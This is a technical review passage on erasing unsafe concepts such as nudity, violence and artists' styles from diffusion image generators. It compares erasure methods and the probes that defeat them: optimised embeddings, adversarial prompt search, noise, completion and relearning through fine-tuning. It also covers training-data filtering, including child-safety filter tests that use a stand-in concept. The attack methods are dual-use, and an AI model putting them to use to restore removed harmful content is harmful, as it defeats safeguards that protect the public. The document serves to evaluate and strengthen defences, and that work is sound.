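Some requests are unsafe even though no single concept in them is. Liu and colleagues point out that a kitchen with knives is harmless, unlike a scene in which someone threatens another person with a knife. Removing the concept of knives would prevent both pictures. Erasing "violence" may not help if the model builds the threatening scene from a knife, two people and a frightened face.

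Scenes that are unsafe because of how several things relate are difficult for both keyword methods and methods that block internal features. A keyword method has no single word to redirect, and a feature-blocking method would have to block the relation while preserving each thing in it. Pairs of images have an advantage in principle, because an unsafe scene and a safe version of it can contain the same people and knife. However, DUO's pairs for guns match "a man, with a gun" with "a man, with peace", which teaches the model to avoid the gun itself.

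AlignGuard's results for hate and harassment are encouraging because both depend heavily on context. The share of images flagged fell from 0.49 to 0.06 for hate and from 0.48 to 0.06 for harassment, though the test prompts came from the same source as the training prompts. A low flagged share also doesn't show whether the model has learned to avoid a harmful combination of elements or just one of the elements. TRuST tested this after removing "boy holding a gun" by checking that the model could still generate boys and guns, but the phrase was known in advance. A test of generalisation would use new combinations and also request each element separately.

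### What a fair comparison would hold constant

None of these experiments compares DUO or AlignGuard with a recent concept-level method, such as ACE or TRuST, on all four kinds of test. The paraphrase and starting-noise experiments cover only concept-level methods, and the direct comparisons on attack prompts are mostly between preference training and ESD or UCE. Training on images therefore plausibly holds up better on unseen prompts than ESD and UCE do, but whether it also holds up better than the newer methods remains an open question.

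A shared base model, as in the eval-unlearn test bench, would be the obvious starting point. The number of denoising steps should also be the same, since several of the results above come from models that generate an image in one step.

The methods should also receive equivalent information about what to remove. If a preference method trains on pictures from 700 detailed prompts, a prompt-based method should receive the same prompts and their safe versions, as far as it can use them. If a method collapses when removing many concepts, as ESD and UCE did in the AlignGuard experiments, researchers should report that separately and add a test on a single concept that all the methods can handle.

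Methods must also be compared at equal retention, or the one that damages the model most will tend to score best. Plotting defence against retention, as Park and colleagues did, solves this better than testing each method at a single setting. The detector that judges the images should not have been used in training, and people should check a sample for ruined images.

The test prompts should come from people or programs that had no hand in the training prompts. Each prompt should be run with several seeds, and the unedited model's rate should be reported alongside. Reliably distinguishing a 16% failure rate from a 20% one takes about 1,400 independent prompts per method, many more than the 95 or 200 in some of these tests. Attacks should have the same access and number of queries against every model.

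## Is the concept gone from the model or only avoided?

An image generator draws a coherent picture whatever the prompt, even if the prompt is a meaningless string of letters. So if someone has tried to remove "dog" from a model and it now responds to the word with a picture of something else, that doesn't prove the model has lost the ability to draw dogs. It may still have the ability, but the word no longer triggers it.

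Whether the concept is gone or only avoided matters most once the weights are public, because anyone can then give the network inputs other than words or train it further.

### Avoidance and destruction

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues call the two possibilities guidance-based avoidance and destruction-based removal. Bayes' rule helps to separate them. The probability of a picture x given the prompt c is

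p(x | c) = p(x) · p(c | x) / p(c)

Under avoidance, erasure lowers p(c | x), so pictures of churches no longer count as a match for the word "church". Guidance then steers the model towards other images, but p(x) stays the same, so some other input may still produce a church. Under destruction, erasure lowers p(x) itself for pictures of churches. The word still steers the model towards churches, but the model produces the most similar thing it can still draw.

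The two mechanisms should produce different substitutes. Lu and colleagues generated 25 pictures per concept at increasing strengths of erasure and tracked their average CLIP vector. With gradient ascent, the pictures moved steadily away from the original concept and settled on one consistent replacement, while with ESD they became varied and resembled pictures made without a prompt. Avoidance can occasionally produce a consistent replacement too, so this evidence alone doesn't identify the mechanism.

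A method's loss doesn't settle the matter either, since even gradient ascent isn't guaranteed to lower p(x). Someone has to probe the finished model.

### Seven erased models under the same probes

Lu and colleagues erased ten objects and three painters' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, with seven methods. Five of the methods were gradient ascent, UCE, RECE and the two versions of ESD. The sixth, Task Vector, trains a copy of the model to draw the concept better and then moves the original weights the opposite way:

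θ_new = θ − 1.75 · (θ_trained − θ)

Its training signal is a set of example pictures, so it is an instance-level method like gradient ascent. The seventh method, STEREO, searches for prompts that bring the concept back and then trains the model not to produce the concept in response to them.

They probed each model in several ways besides ordinary prompts:

- An optimised embedding is an artificial word, learned from pictures of the concept, that evokes it as strongly as the erased model allows.
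- The UnlearnDiffAtk search looks for ordinary tokens that have the same effect.
- In the completion test, the original model performs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model does the rest.
- The noise test adds extra randomness during generation and keeps the result that looks most like the concept.

The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased object. The last column gives the share in which it recognised other objects that the model should still draw. The table leaves out the three styles, which Lu and colleagues scored only with CLIP.

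| Method | Ordinary prompt | Optimised embedding | Prompt search | Completion after 10 steps | Extra noise | Other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
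| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |

With ordinary prompts, all seven methods look successful. With an optimised embedding, the UCE models drew the erased object in 71.2% of pictures, close to the unedited model's 78.0%, while gradient ascent stayed at 0.6%. UCE had disconnected the word from the object but left most of the model's ability to draw it.

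General damage can't explain that figure, because the models still drew other objects in 52.2% of pictures after ascent. If ascent had merely made them worse at drawing everything, the erased object should have come back at a similar rate. An ascent method therefore removed whole concepts more thoroughly than prompt redirection did, but it also did much more damage to the models' ability to draw other content.

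The concept had not vanished completely, however. The embedding search may fail because gradient ascent has made it harder, even if the model could still draw the object. The prompt search is usually the weaker probe, but against gradient ascent it did better than the embedding search, at 6.5%. Lu and colleagues also show a church that reappeared with extra noise after both searches had failed.

STEREO doesn't fit a simple contrast between images and words, because it works from the concept's name but resisted most probes about as well as ascent and preserved about as much. Its main weakness was the completion test. Task Vector preserved more than either and never exceeded 11% in the table, but it failed a different probe. Lu and colleagues blanked out a square covering about a fifth of a picture and asked each model to fill it in. The Task Vector model restored a recognisable *Starry Night*,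 while the ascent and STEREO models produced little that was meaningful. The classifier's scores for this probe are less useful, because it was given the whole picture, including the four fifths that the model hadn't drawn.

### What the ascent trained on

The forget set probably explains why gradient ascent succeeded here but left similar faces untouched in the single-face experiments. For each concept, Lu and colleagues trained on 500 varied pictures generated by the original model, together with their prompts, so nobody had to collect real photographs. Five hundred examples can define a category in a way that one photograph can't. Most runs took 60 steps of 20 pictures each, but for the English springer spaniel and the garbage truck, they stopped after 10 steps to limit the damage.

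In the comparison, ESD was trained for only 200 steps, instead of the 1,000 in its original paper. Longer training might have removed the concept more thoroughly and done more damage to the model.

Lu and colleagues tested no preference-trained model. The nearest evidence is DUO's defence against a learned token for nudity, but ruined pictures made that defence look stronger than it was. Lu and colleagues also left abstract concepts such as violence outside the scope of their study. Golf balls look fairly alike, and destroying everything a model can draw as violence could do far more collateral damage than destroying golf balls did.

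Avoiding the concept through redirection is a reasonable but incomplete defence for a hosted service. UCE kept other objects recognisable in 75.0% of pictures, against 52.2% for ascent, and users of a hosted service can't supply an embedding or an unfinished picture. But they can type in a prompt that someone else's search has found, and the prompt search succeeded against UCE in 26.8% of cases.

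### Whether pictures of the concept stay likely

*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues, 2024) takes a captioned picture of the erased concept and runs the erased model's denoising process backwards to find a starting noise that would produce the picture. If the concept is gone, the noise should be very unusual, or the picture generated from it should come out badly.

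Stable Diffusion 1.4 starts from a vector z of 16,384 random numbers. The negative log-likelihood of a given z is

½ · ‖z‖² + 8,192 · ln(2π)

For ordinary random noise this comes to about 23,250, and it rarely strays more than 300 either way. Rusanovsky and colleagues computed it for pictures of the erased concept and for everyday photographs, then compared how far each group lay from random noise:

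relative distance = (distance for the erased concept) / (distance for everyday photographs)

A value near 1 means that the erased concept's pictures are no more unusual to the model than everyday ones. Successful erasure should give a high value.

They tested nine erasure methods and six concepts, though not every combination. The highest value was 2.49, for ESD on parachutes, and even there the two groups overlapped. Many values were close to those of the unedited model, and some were below 1. The pictures were also accurate, typically with an error of at most about 6% of the brightness range. For each of five pictures per concept, they found at least ten quite different starting noises that worked, so blocking one of them would do little.

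Running the process backwards doesn't work equally well on every picture, which counts against the objection that it might recover anything at all. Rusanovsky and colleagues cut a photograph of a church into small squares, shuffled them and repeated the procedure on a model trained to unlearn churches. The reconstruction error was about 18%, and the negative log-likelihood rose from 23,050 for the intact photograph to 23,890 for the shuffled one, far outside the normal range.

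A stricter control than a shuffled photograph would be a model trained from scratch without churches, which might reconstruct a church from what it had learned about walls, windows and towers. Rusanovsky and colleagues count such generalisation as memory, so by their definition a model never trained on churches could fail the test. Their result shows that the model can still be made to produce pictures of the concept, but it is weaker evidence that the model has kept information specific to it.

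The practical danger is also limited, since whoever runs this procedure must already have the picture. The nine methods included EraseDiff but not plain gradient ascent. Pictures of the concepts EraseDiff had removed were recoverable too, so using example images as the training signal doesn't guarantee that the concept is destroyed.

### Auditing the model without a prompt

In *No Concept Escapes the Audit*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that most methods edit too small a part of the network to remove anything. Many methods rewrite the cross-attention keys and values, which hold 2.23% of the U-Net's parameters in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 13.27% in SDXL. The remaining layers can still complete a partly formed image of a golf ball.

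They checked this with an audit that Sharma and colleagues developed in 2024. The original model draws the concept, the auditor adds noise up to 60% of the way through the noising process, and the model with the concept erased removes the noise using an empty prompt. A classifier then gives its confidence, from 0 to 1, that the concept is present. Low confidence suggests removal. Deng and colleagues define the audit's other measure, a retrieval score, as similarity to the original picture, but they treat higher values as better. Both can't be right if the score measures removal.

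Their own method, AVCE, tries to pass this audit by editing self-attention as well as cross-attention. Self-attention layers let different parts of the picture exchange information and receive no text directly. The method has three stages:

1. Search around the concept's embedding for other embeddings that still evoke it, and combine them into one point where the model is weakest.
2. Calculate new cross-attention weights that send this point to the output for an empty prompt, and shrink the self-attention weights along the directions that carry the concept.
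3. Fine-tune the two kinds of layer alternately, with a loss that checks whether either can still produce the concept without the other, and with neutral prompts to protect other content.

For a single concept with direction v, the shrinking in stage 2 is

W_new = W · (I + κ · vvᵀ)⁻¹

If v has length 1 and κ = 1, this halves the part of the input along v and leaves the part perpendicular to v unchanged.

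Deng and colleagues used AVCE to remove ten objects at once from SDXL. A classifier then recognised the objects in 8.2% of the model's pictures, compared with 87.2% for the original model. The audit confidence was 0.18 for AVCE, 0.62 for STEREO and 0.85 for ESD. FID rose from 11.92 to 14.87, about as much as with the other methods that remained usable. For nudity, AVCE reduced detections of body parts on I2P from 694 to 77, while the best competing method left 236. Its audit confidence was 0.21, and STEREO again had the second-lowest, at 0.65.

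The gap is large, but the object experiment doesn't show that the competing methods hid the concept. STEREO's model still drew recognisable target objects in 72% of pictures from ordinary prompts, so a high audit score was to be expected. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, STEREO brought the rate to zero on the older model with one object at a time, which suggests that removing ten objects at once from SDXL was too much for it. The claim that a method can block prompts and still keep the concept rests more on Deng and colleagues' experiment with golf balls in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and on Lu and colleagues' probes.

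AVCE also had an advantage in the audit, because its training loss measures much the same thing. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that other probes might find traces that this one misses. They did not test any attack designed against AVCE or train the finished model further. Even so, AVCE works from the concept's prompt and internal features, so its results are evidence against the view that concept-level methods can only achieve avoidance.

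### Concepts that return during harmless training

Further training is another way to test whether an erased concept remains in a model. If a model is trained on pictures of nudity after nudity has been erased, and it then draws nudity, the result is hard to interpret, because a model that had never been trained on the concept would learn it from those pictures too. Training on harmless pictures that contain no nudity gives clearer evidence. If the model then draws nudity again, most of what it needed to do so must still have been in the weights.

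*Unstable Unlearning* (2024) describes this as a new kind of vulnerability, in which further training causes a model to relearn a forgotten concept. George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, measured it on Stable Diffusion 1.4. For each erased concept, they chose ten others, some closely related to it and some only distantly. For the golf ball, these ranged from golf clubs and tees to yoga mats and piano keyboards. They trained the erased model on 50 pictures of each, one concept after another, and used a classifier to screen out any picture that showed the erased concept.

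The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier found the erased concept before and after this training. The Receler method adds small "eraser" modules to the network.

| Method | Golf ball | Van Gogh's style | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98% | 98% | 95% |
| ESD | 0% → 54% | 8% → 44% | 24% → 73% |
| SalUn | 0% → 46% | 15% → 70% | – |
| EraseDiff | – | 13% → 60% | – |
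| MACE | 0% → 15% | – | 16% → 70% |
| UCE | 1% → 11% | 31% → 53% | – |
| Receler | 0% → 4% | 0% → 13% | 0% → 61% |

Nudity returned with every method that had largely removed it. Receler had reduced it to zero, but harmless training brought it back to 61%. EraseDiff, which learns from example images, did no better on Van Gogh's style than the methods that learn from words.

After harmless training, only 11% of golf balls returned with UCE, although the optimised embedding had recovered erased objects from UCE models in 71.2% of pictures. The ability to draw a golf ball was probably still there in both experiments. UCE changes how the network responds to the phrase "golf ball", and training on other phrases does little to reverse that. ESD-u alters layers that the network uses for everything, so training on anything can overwrite the change. A concept's failure to return after harmless training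 therefore doesn't prove that it has gone, although its return is good evidence that it hadn't.

The screening may have missed some golf balls, and pictures of golf tees and driving ranges are related to the target. The abstract of *The Illusion of Unlearning* states that concepts also return after training with general or unrelated prompts. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, discussed below, found the same for nudity after training on harmless pictures, but with smaller increases.

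*An Illusion of Unlearning?* points to a similar weakness in networks that end in a classifier. It reports that many leading methods appear to succeed mainly because the network's last-layer features no longer line up with the classifier. If the features themselves survive, a little training could restore the alignment.

### Making relearning slower

Some unlearning methods are designed for models that people will train further after release. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2024) adds a second objective to existing erasure methods. During unlearning, the procedure repeatedly simulates a few steps of harmful training on a copy of the model. It then adjusts the real weights so that such steps would teach the copy little and would damage related content the model had retained.

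Write L_F for the error on the harmful pictures, with gradient g_F, and g_R for the gradient of the error on harmless ones. For a simulated step of size τ, the added loss is approximately

−L_F + τ · ‖g_F‖² + τ · ζ · (g_F · g_R)

The first term is gradient ascent. The second shortens the gradient on harmful pictures. One step of relearning lowers the error by about τ · ‖g_F‖², so halving the gradient's length cuts the progress per step to a quarter. The third term, with weight ζ, pushes this gradient more than 90 degrees away from the gradient on related concepts, so a step towards relearning nudity makes the model worse at drawing related things, such as women or skin. Gao and colleagues call this self-destruction.

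They tested the defence on Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose original version produced nudity for 97.2% of the test prompts. Each cell gives the rate without the defence, then with it.

| Method | Before further training | After 300 steps on harmful pictures | After 300 steps on harmless pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 6.3% / 0.0% | 34.5% / 26.1% | 14.8% / 4.2% |
| SDD | 1.4% / 0.0% | 54.2% / 48.6% | 18.3% / 7.7% |
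| UCE | 16.9% / 1.4% | 36.6% / 25.4% | 26.8% / 4.2% |
| RECE | 4.9% / 4.2% | 22.5% / 13.4% | 7.7% / 5.6% |

Safe self-Distillation Diffusion (SDD) redirects the concept to the empty prompt. The defence worked well against accidental return, keeping every model in the table under 8% after harmless training. It mostly just delayed deliberate relearning. In a version of ESD that trains the whole U-Net, 50 steps on harmful pictures brought the nudity rate to 32.4% without the defence and 2.1% with it. After 300 steps, the rates were 55.6% and 33.1%. The defence made ordinary pictures modestly worse, raising FID from 16.01 to 16.98 for ESD-u and from 17.59 to 19.20 for UCE.

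Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, argue that raising the error on harmful pictures, as gradient ascent does, can't be enough. Their argument uses mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For a harmful input x, the activations z inside the network and the final output y,

MI(x; z) ≥ MI(x; y)

Processing can lose information about the input but can't add any, so the inner layers always carry at least as much as the output. Training that spoils the output may leave the inner layers intact, and an attacker then only has to reconnect them to the output. GIFT therefore combines gradient ascent with a second loss that pushes each layer's activations on harmful pictures towards random noise with the same mean and variance. It alternates these updates with ordinary training on safe pictures.

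The inequality shows only that ascent could leave usable information behind. Abdalla and colleagues compared GIFT with ESD and an earlier defence called IMMA, but not with ascent alone. An ESD model trained on 20 pictures in Van Gogh's style recovered the style within about 100 steps. They concluded that an attacker could train it about as easily as an ordinary Stable Diffusion model. GIFT blocked the style for about 600 steps. After that, the model began to copy the training pictures but couldn't apply the style to a new subject, such as a cat. IMMA kept producing pure noise for much longer, but it did more harm to safe content. GIFT handles one concept at a time and needs representative pictures of it. Abdalla and colleagues don't claim that it would stop every future method.

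Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, tried to measure resistance with a single number. They train the unlearned model on the forgotten data and add up the excess error along the way:

delay = Σ over steps t of (error after t steps − lowest achievable error)

If the excess error runs 4, 2, 1, 0, the delay is 7. If it runs 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, the delay is 10, so a higher number means slower relearning. For a convex loss and plain gradient descent, they proved that

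delay ≤ (λ_max / λ_min) · (starting error − lowest achievable error)

where λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest curvatures of the loss at the unlearned weights. The bound suggests two ways to slow relearning. Gradient ascent raises the starting error, and random noise in the weights should make the curvature more uneven, which slows descent.

On Stable Diffusion, Tran and Woo's additions to ESD and SalUn made relearning slightly faster, contrary to the prediction. The delay for ESD fell from 538.0 to 526.7 with gradient ascent and to 517.2 with both ascent and noise. For SalUn, it fell from 530.4 to 523.8 and 506.5 respectively. Yet in their abstract they report strong resistance to relearning in generative tasks. They attribute the faster relearning to Adam, the training algorithm they had to use in place of plain gradient descent. The differences are at most 5%, and the loss of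 a real image generator isn't convex, so the bound was never guaranteed to apply.

Lu and colleagues applied gradient ascent alone to hundreds of pictures of a concept, which none of these relearning experiments did. In their study, this method resisted an optimised embedding better than any other, but it is still unknown how quickly the removed concept would return under further training.

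## Does removing the images from the training data remove the concept?

Developers can leave images out of the training data and train a new model from scratch instead of unlearning them. This is the strongest form of instance removal, because an image that was never in the training data can't have influenced the weights. The retrained model is therefore the standard for success when the request is to delete particular photographs. For a concept, it marks the limit of what cancelling the influence of example images can achieve.

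### Removal and suppression

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, argue that even perfect deletion guarantees nothing about what a model will produce. They distinguish two goals that people call unlearning: removal, which eliminates the influence of particular training data on the weights, and suppression, which keeps certain content out of the model's outputs. Achieving one doesn't achieve the other. If a law requires a company to remove a photograph, preventing users from seeing it may not be enough, and a model trained without the photograph may still produce something very similar.

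Their argument depends on the difference between observed data and latent patterns. A training image is an item in a dataset, so someone can find and delete it. A concept is a pattern the model learns across many items, and no single item contains it. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, a developer deletes every copyrighted picture of Spiderman and retrains the model. Photographs of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween may remain, and the new model could learn his appearance from them. The developer could also delete everything related to comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form. That might work, but the model would lose far more than Spiderman. Nothing in the data marks the boundary between deleting too little and too much.

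The argument shows only that deleting images doesn't guarantee that the model can't produce the concept. Bogen and colleagues accept that deletion may make such pictures less likely, but experiments are needed to measure by how much. The Spiderman example also covers two problems. The Halloween photographs show Spiderman's costume, so a more careful developer could have deleted them. If the model instead assembled him from red cloth, webs and acrobats, there would be no picture of Spiderman left to delete.

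### Images that the filter misses

Bogen and colleagues describe a real case of incomplete deletion. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, could still draw Mickey Mouse. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of him, but it did include people's own photographs of him, for instance from Disney World.

Stable Diffusion 2 is the best-known attempt to remove nudity by filtering the training data. Its developer, Stability AI, used an automatic filter to remove adult content. According to the company's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the filter for version 2.0 also removed a large share of the pictures of people. The company therefore loosened the filter and trained the model further to produce version 2.1.

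Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 could still draw nudity. Gandikota and colleagues found this for version 2.0 on the I2P prompts. On the same prompts, applying ESD to version 1.4 removed more nudity than filtering the training data had. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) reports the same failure in version 2.1. In *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024) gave three versions of Stable Diffusion 1,334 prompts likely to produce unsafe images and generated ten pictures for each. A safety checker flagged 20.9% of the pictures from version 1.5, 14.4% from version 2.1 and 11.3% from SDXL, whose training data Stability AI has not described. Version 2.1 produced fewer sexual images in response to explicit words, but some art-related prompts still produced nude figures.

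These results are weak evidence about whether a model could still generate nudity if every nude image were removed from its training data. The filter removed only pictures with a high score for adult content, so many milder or artistic nudes probably stayed in the data. Version 2.1 also has a different text encoder from version 1.5, so the filter may not account for the whole improvement.

The particular pictures of a category that remain matter little, as long as there are enough of them. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of models on sets of celebrity faces with no pictures in common. With up to 100 faces each, the models reproduced their own training images. With 100,000 each, the two models generated nearly identical faces from the same starting noise, and these faces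 no longer resembled pictures in either training set. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) reports similar agreement with 30,000 faces per model, even between different network designs.

However, *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) found that two such models diverge when the input contains only a little noise, which is when the finest details form. The particular training images therefore still affect detail, but the general structure of a face comes from what the images share, so replacing every training image can leave the concept almost unchanged.

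In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many training images a model needs to imitate a person's face or an artist's style. Training many models with different numbers of Van Gogh's paintings would have cost millions of dollars, so they compared different people and artists within existing versions of Stable Diffusion. They counted how often each appeared in the training data, generated 1,000 pictures for each, and looked for the count at which the imitations suddenly improved. The threshold was between 200 and 600 images, depending on the model and on whether the target was a face or a style.

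The count for Van Gogh was about 213,000 images. To get below the threshold, a filter would have to find between 99.7% and 99.9% of them. One that found 94% would leave almost 12,800. The threshold is only a rough guide, because the method assumes that all styles are about equally easy to learn and that every picture contributes equally. It applies to individual people and styles, so a broad category such as nudity may have a different threshold.

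Removing the images can remove the concept if the filter is good enough. In *GLIDE*, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) describe an OpenAI image generator and a smaller version trained without pictures of people. They tuned their filter to miss fewer than 1% of such pictures and found no misses in a batch of 1,024 images. They then tried to make the smaller model draw people with prompts designed to defeat the filtering, but it produced no recognisable humans.

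This is the strongest evidence in favour of deletion, although the model had only 300 million parameters, compared with 3.5 billion for the full GLIDE. The check also couldn't show that the data contained no people, because finding none in 1,024 pictures is compatible with a true share of about 0.3%, or 300,000 in every hundred million. When Nichol and colleagues used a public CLIP model to steer the filtered generator, some recognisable facial expressions appeared. That CLIP model had learned from unfiltered data, so it could supply some of what the generator lacked.

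Most developers want a model that can draw people, so they need to filter out something narrower than all images of people. Child-safety organisations recommend keeping pictures of children out of training sets that contain adult content, because a model trained on both might combine them. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, defended the filter in Stable Diffusion 2 on similar grounds, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests*.

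*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tested the recommendation using a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. It compared more than 20 ways of detecting children in a dataset. The best found 94% of the pictures of children and wrongly flagged 35% of the other pictures. A filter that missed 6% would leave millions of pictures of children in a dataset of billions.

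They then trained models from scratch on two datasets, with and without filtering, and asked people to judge the results. About 9,800 pictures of children remained in the smaller dataset after filtering, and about 519,000 in the larger one. The filtered models produced the stand-in less often, but 12 attempts were enough for a 95% chance of success with the smaller dataset, and 9 with the larger. If one attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

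1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

so a requirement of 12 attempts corresponds to a success rate of about 22% per picture.

The filter did change what the models learned, since the people in the successful pictures looked at least six years older than those from the unfiltered models. This is plausibly because detectors miss older teenagers more often and the model also draws on the remaining pictures of young adults. If so, the concept survives mainly at its boundary with permitted content. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that the real content is more complex than their stand-in, so a model may not be equally able to produce both. They expect filtering to protect larger models less, because more pictures would slip through.

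A forget set used after training is also incomplete. If unlearning only matched retraining without those images, unlearning a few hundred pictures of nudity would change almost nothing, because the model would keep what it had learned from all the others. Removing a concept therefore requires going further than retraining without the forget set. When Alberti and colleagues made a T-shirt less likely than it was under a retrained model, they overshot the standard for data deletion. For nudity, such an overshoot is desirable if it extends to similar pictures outside the forget set.

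Gradient ascent experiments by Lu and colleagues, which used 500 varied pictures per object, suggest that removing the images from the training data can remove the concept. The forget set should include borderline cases, because they are the most likely to remain after unlearning.

### Concepts assembled from other images

Filtering out every image of a concept may still fail to remove it if the model can build the concept from other things it learned. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, studied this with simple artificial images, controlling exactly which combinations appeared in training. Their diffusion models first memorised the training data, then learned to produce combinations missing from it, starting with those most similar to the training examples.

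The model's success on a new combination depended on the product of its abilities with the separate parts. If a picture needs three parts and the model gets each right half the time, the combination succeeds in about 12.5% of cases (0.5³). At 90% for each part, it succeeds in 73%. This explains why the ability to combine parts can seem to appear suddenly during training. It also means that removing one essential part can block the combination, which is the reasoning behind removing pictures of children from a dataset with adult content.

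For larger models the evidence is mixed. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) steers a trained model towards combinations it never saw in training, and concludes that the model already encodes them. The model in those tests had learned every part separately, but knowing the parts isn't always enough. The full GLIDE model could draw a corgi with a bow tie and a birthday hat, but it failed when Nichol and colleagues asked for a cat with eight legs or a car with triangular wheels.

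Creţu and colleagues came closest to testing a perfect filter. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on Sprigatito, a Pokémon that first appeared after the model was trained, so the training data couldn't have included a picture of it. They prompted the model with the character's name and with 20 written descriptions, generating five pictures for each description, and none of the results showed Sprigatito. The model's ability to draw cats didn't enable it to draw this character.

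The result fits the argument of Bogen and colleagues, who say only that a deleted concept might return, but it also suggests that the risk depends heavily on the concept. A fictional character has a specific design that a general description may not convey. A threatening scene with a knife consists of familiar objects and people, so deleting every example of it would probably achieve much less. Nudity falls in between, because a model can learn a good deal about bodies from swimwear, sculpture and medical pictures. How much it can infer from them is unknown, because nobody has trained a large generator on data that includes people but certainly no nudity.

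A model may be able to assemble an unwanted scene that was missing from its training data. Filtering cannot remove such a scene because there are no images of it to delete, but unlearning after training can target it. The developer can generate pictures of the scene and use them as a forget set, or pair them with safe versions. The retain set should then include each part of the scene on its own. This approach covers only combinations that the developer has thought of.

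### Concepts that return after a little training

Deletion also doesn't stop the model from learning the concept later. In experiments by Creţu and colleagues, further training on 1,000 ordinary pictures of children removed most of the filter's protection. The filtered models then needed at most one more attempt than the unfiltered ones to produce the stand-in, and the difference in apparent age shrank to about three years.

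Missed images could have helped in that case, but they can't explain the result for the character Sprigatito. After training on 200 pictures of it, Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew the character wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts. The name contains "gatito", Spanish for a small cat, which might have helped the model. When the letters were scrambled and more of the model was trained, it still succeeded in 85 of 100 attempts. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering gives limited protection to models whose weights stay private and none to models with public weights.

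The same thing happens with painting styles. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained a generator on 9.11 million photographs after filtering out art. They replaced the usual CLIP text encoder with BERT, a language model that has never processed images, so that no knowledge of paintings could enter through the encoder. They checked 10,000 training pictures by hand and found no paintings, though about 70 contained other art, mostly sculptures, logos and installations. They then trained a small adapter for each of 17 artists, using 9 to 50 paintings per artist (22 on average).

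In a user study, 76.2% of participants thought that pictures from the model trained on photographs matched the artist's style better than pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name. That comparison favours the model trained on photographs, because it received example paintings and Stable Diffusion received only a name. When Ren and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion the same kind of adapter, the two models were about equal. Earlier exposure to art still helped in some cases. For example, StyleAligned, a method that copies a style from a reference picture, scored 0.47 for style similarity when used with Stable Diffusion and only 0.22 when used with the model trained on photographs.

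Ren and colleagues also estimated which training images had most influenced some of the generated pictures. For a picture in the style of Picasso, the top five were all paintings from the small set of examples. For pictures in the styles of Matisse and Lichtenstein, the top five included ordinary photographs. A model can apparently learn much of what it needs to imitate a painter from photographs, and a few examples can supply the rest. Ren and colleagues see this as a way to build art generators with artists' consent, but they warn that restricting the training data may not protect an artist's style.

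An average of 22 paintings is far below the threshold of 200 to 600 that Verma and colleagues estimated. An adapter can learn from so few because it trains on them repeatedly, whereas in the original training a few hundred pictures are mixed with billions of others. Keeping a concept below the threshold during the original training therefore provides little protection once users can train the model further. When users complained that Stability AI had filtered out adult content, Mostaque replied that they could fine-tune Stable Diffusion on such content, The Decoder reports.

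These results quantify a difficulty in interpreting relearning from pictures of the concept itself. If a model that never had the concept can learn it from 22 or 200 pictures, an unlearned model that needs about as many may have retained nothing.

Researchers could measure what remains of a concept more directly by comparing how quickly the unlearned model and a model without the concept learn it from the same pictures. Without retraining a large model, they could teach Stable Diffusion 1.4 a character newer than the model, unlearn it, and test whether the unlearned model relearns the character faster than the original learns it. If it doesn't, the unlearning has matched perfect deletion on this measure. But a developer who wants to protect public weights against deliberate relearning would have to make the concept harder to learn than it is for a model that never had it.

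## What else the model loses

An image generator uses many of the same internal features to draw a horse and a donkey. Training that weakens those features to remove horses tends to make the model worse at drawing donkeys too, and stronger removal usually does more damage. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, concepts removed with gradient ascent were harder to recover than those removed with UCE, but gradient ascent left the model less able to draw other objects. Researchers don't yet know how much of this damage is unavoidable, and the usual image-quality scores don't measure all of it.

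### Concept entanglement

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (*You Can't Have It Both Ways*, 2026) argue that overlap between concepts sets a limit that no unlearning method can beat. They look at the activations in one cross-attention layer, halfway through generation. A concept's region is the set of activations produced by prompts whose images show that concept. The entanglement coefficient κ is the share of the target concept's region, by volume, that overlaps other concepts' regions after every region is widened slightly. It ranges from 0 (no overlap) to 1.

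The argument has four steps:

1. After unlearning, the probability that a picture shows the target must be at most ε for every prompt, including prompts that used to produce it every time.
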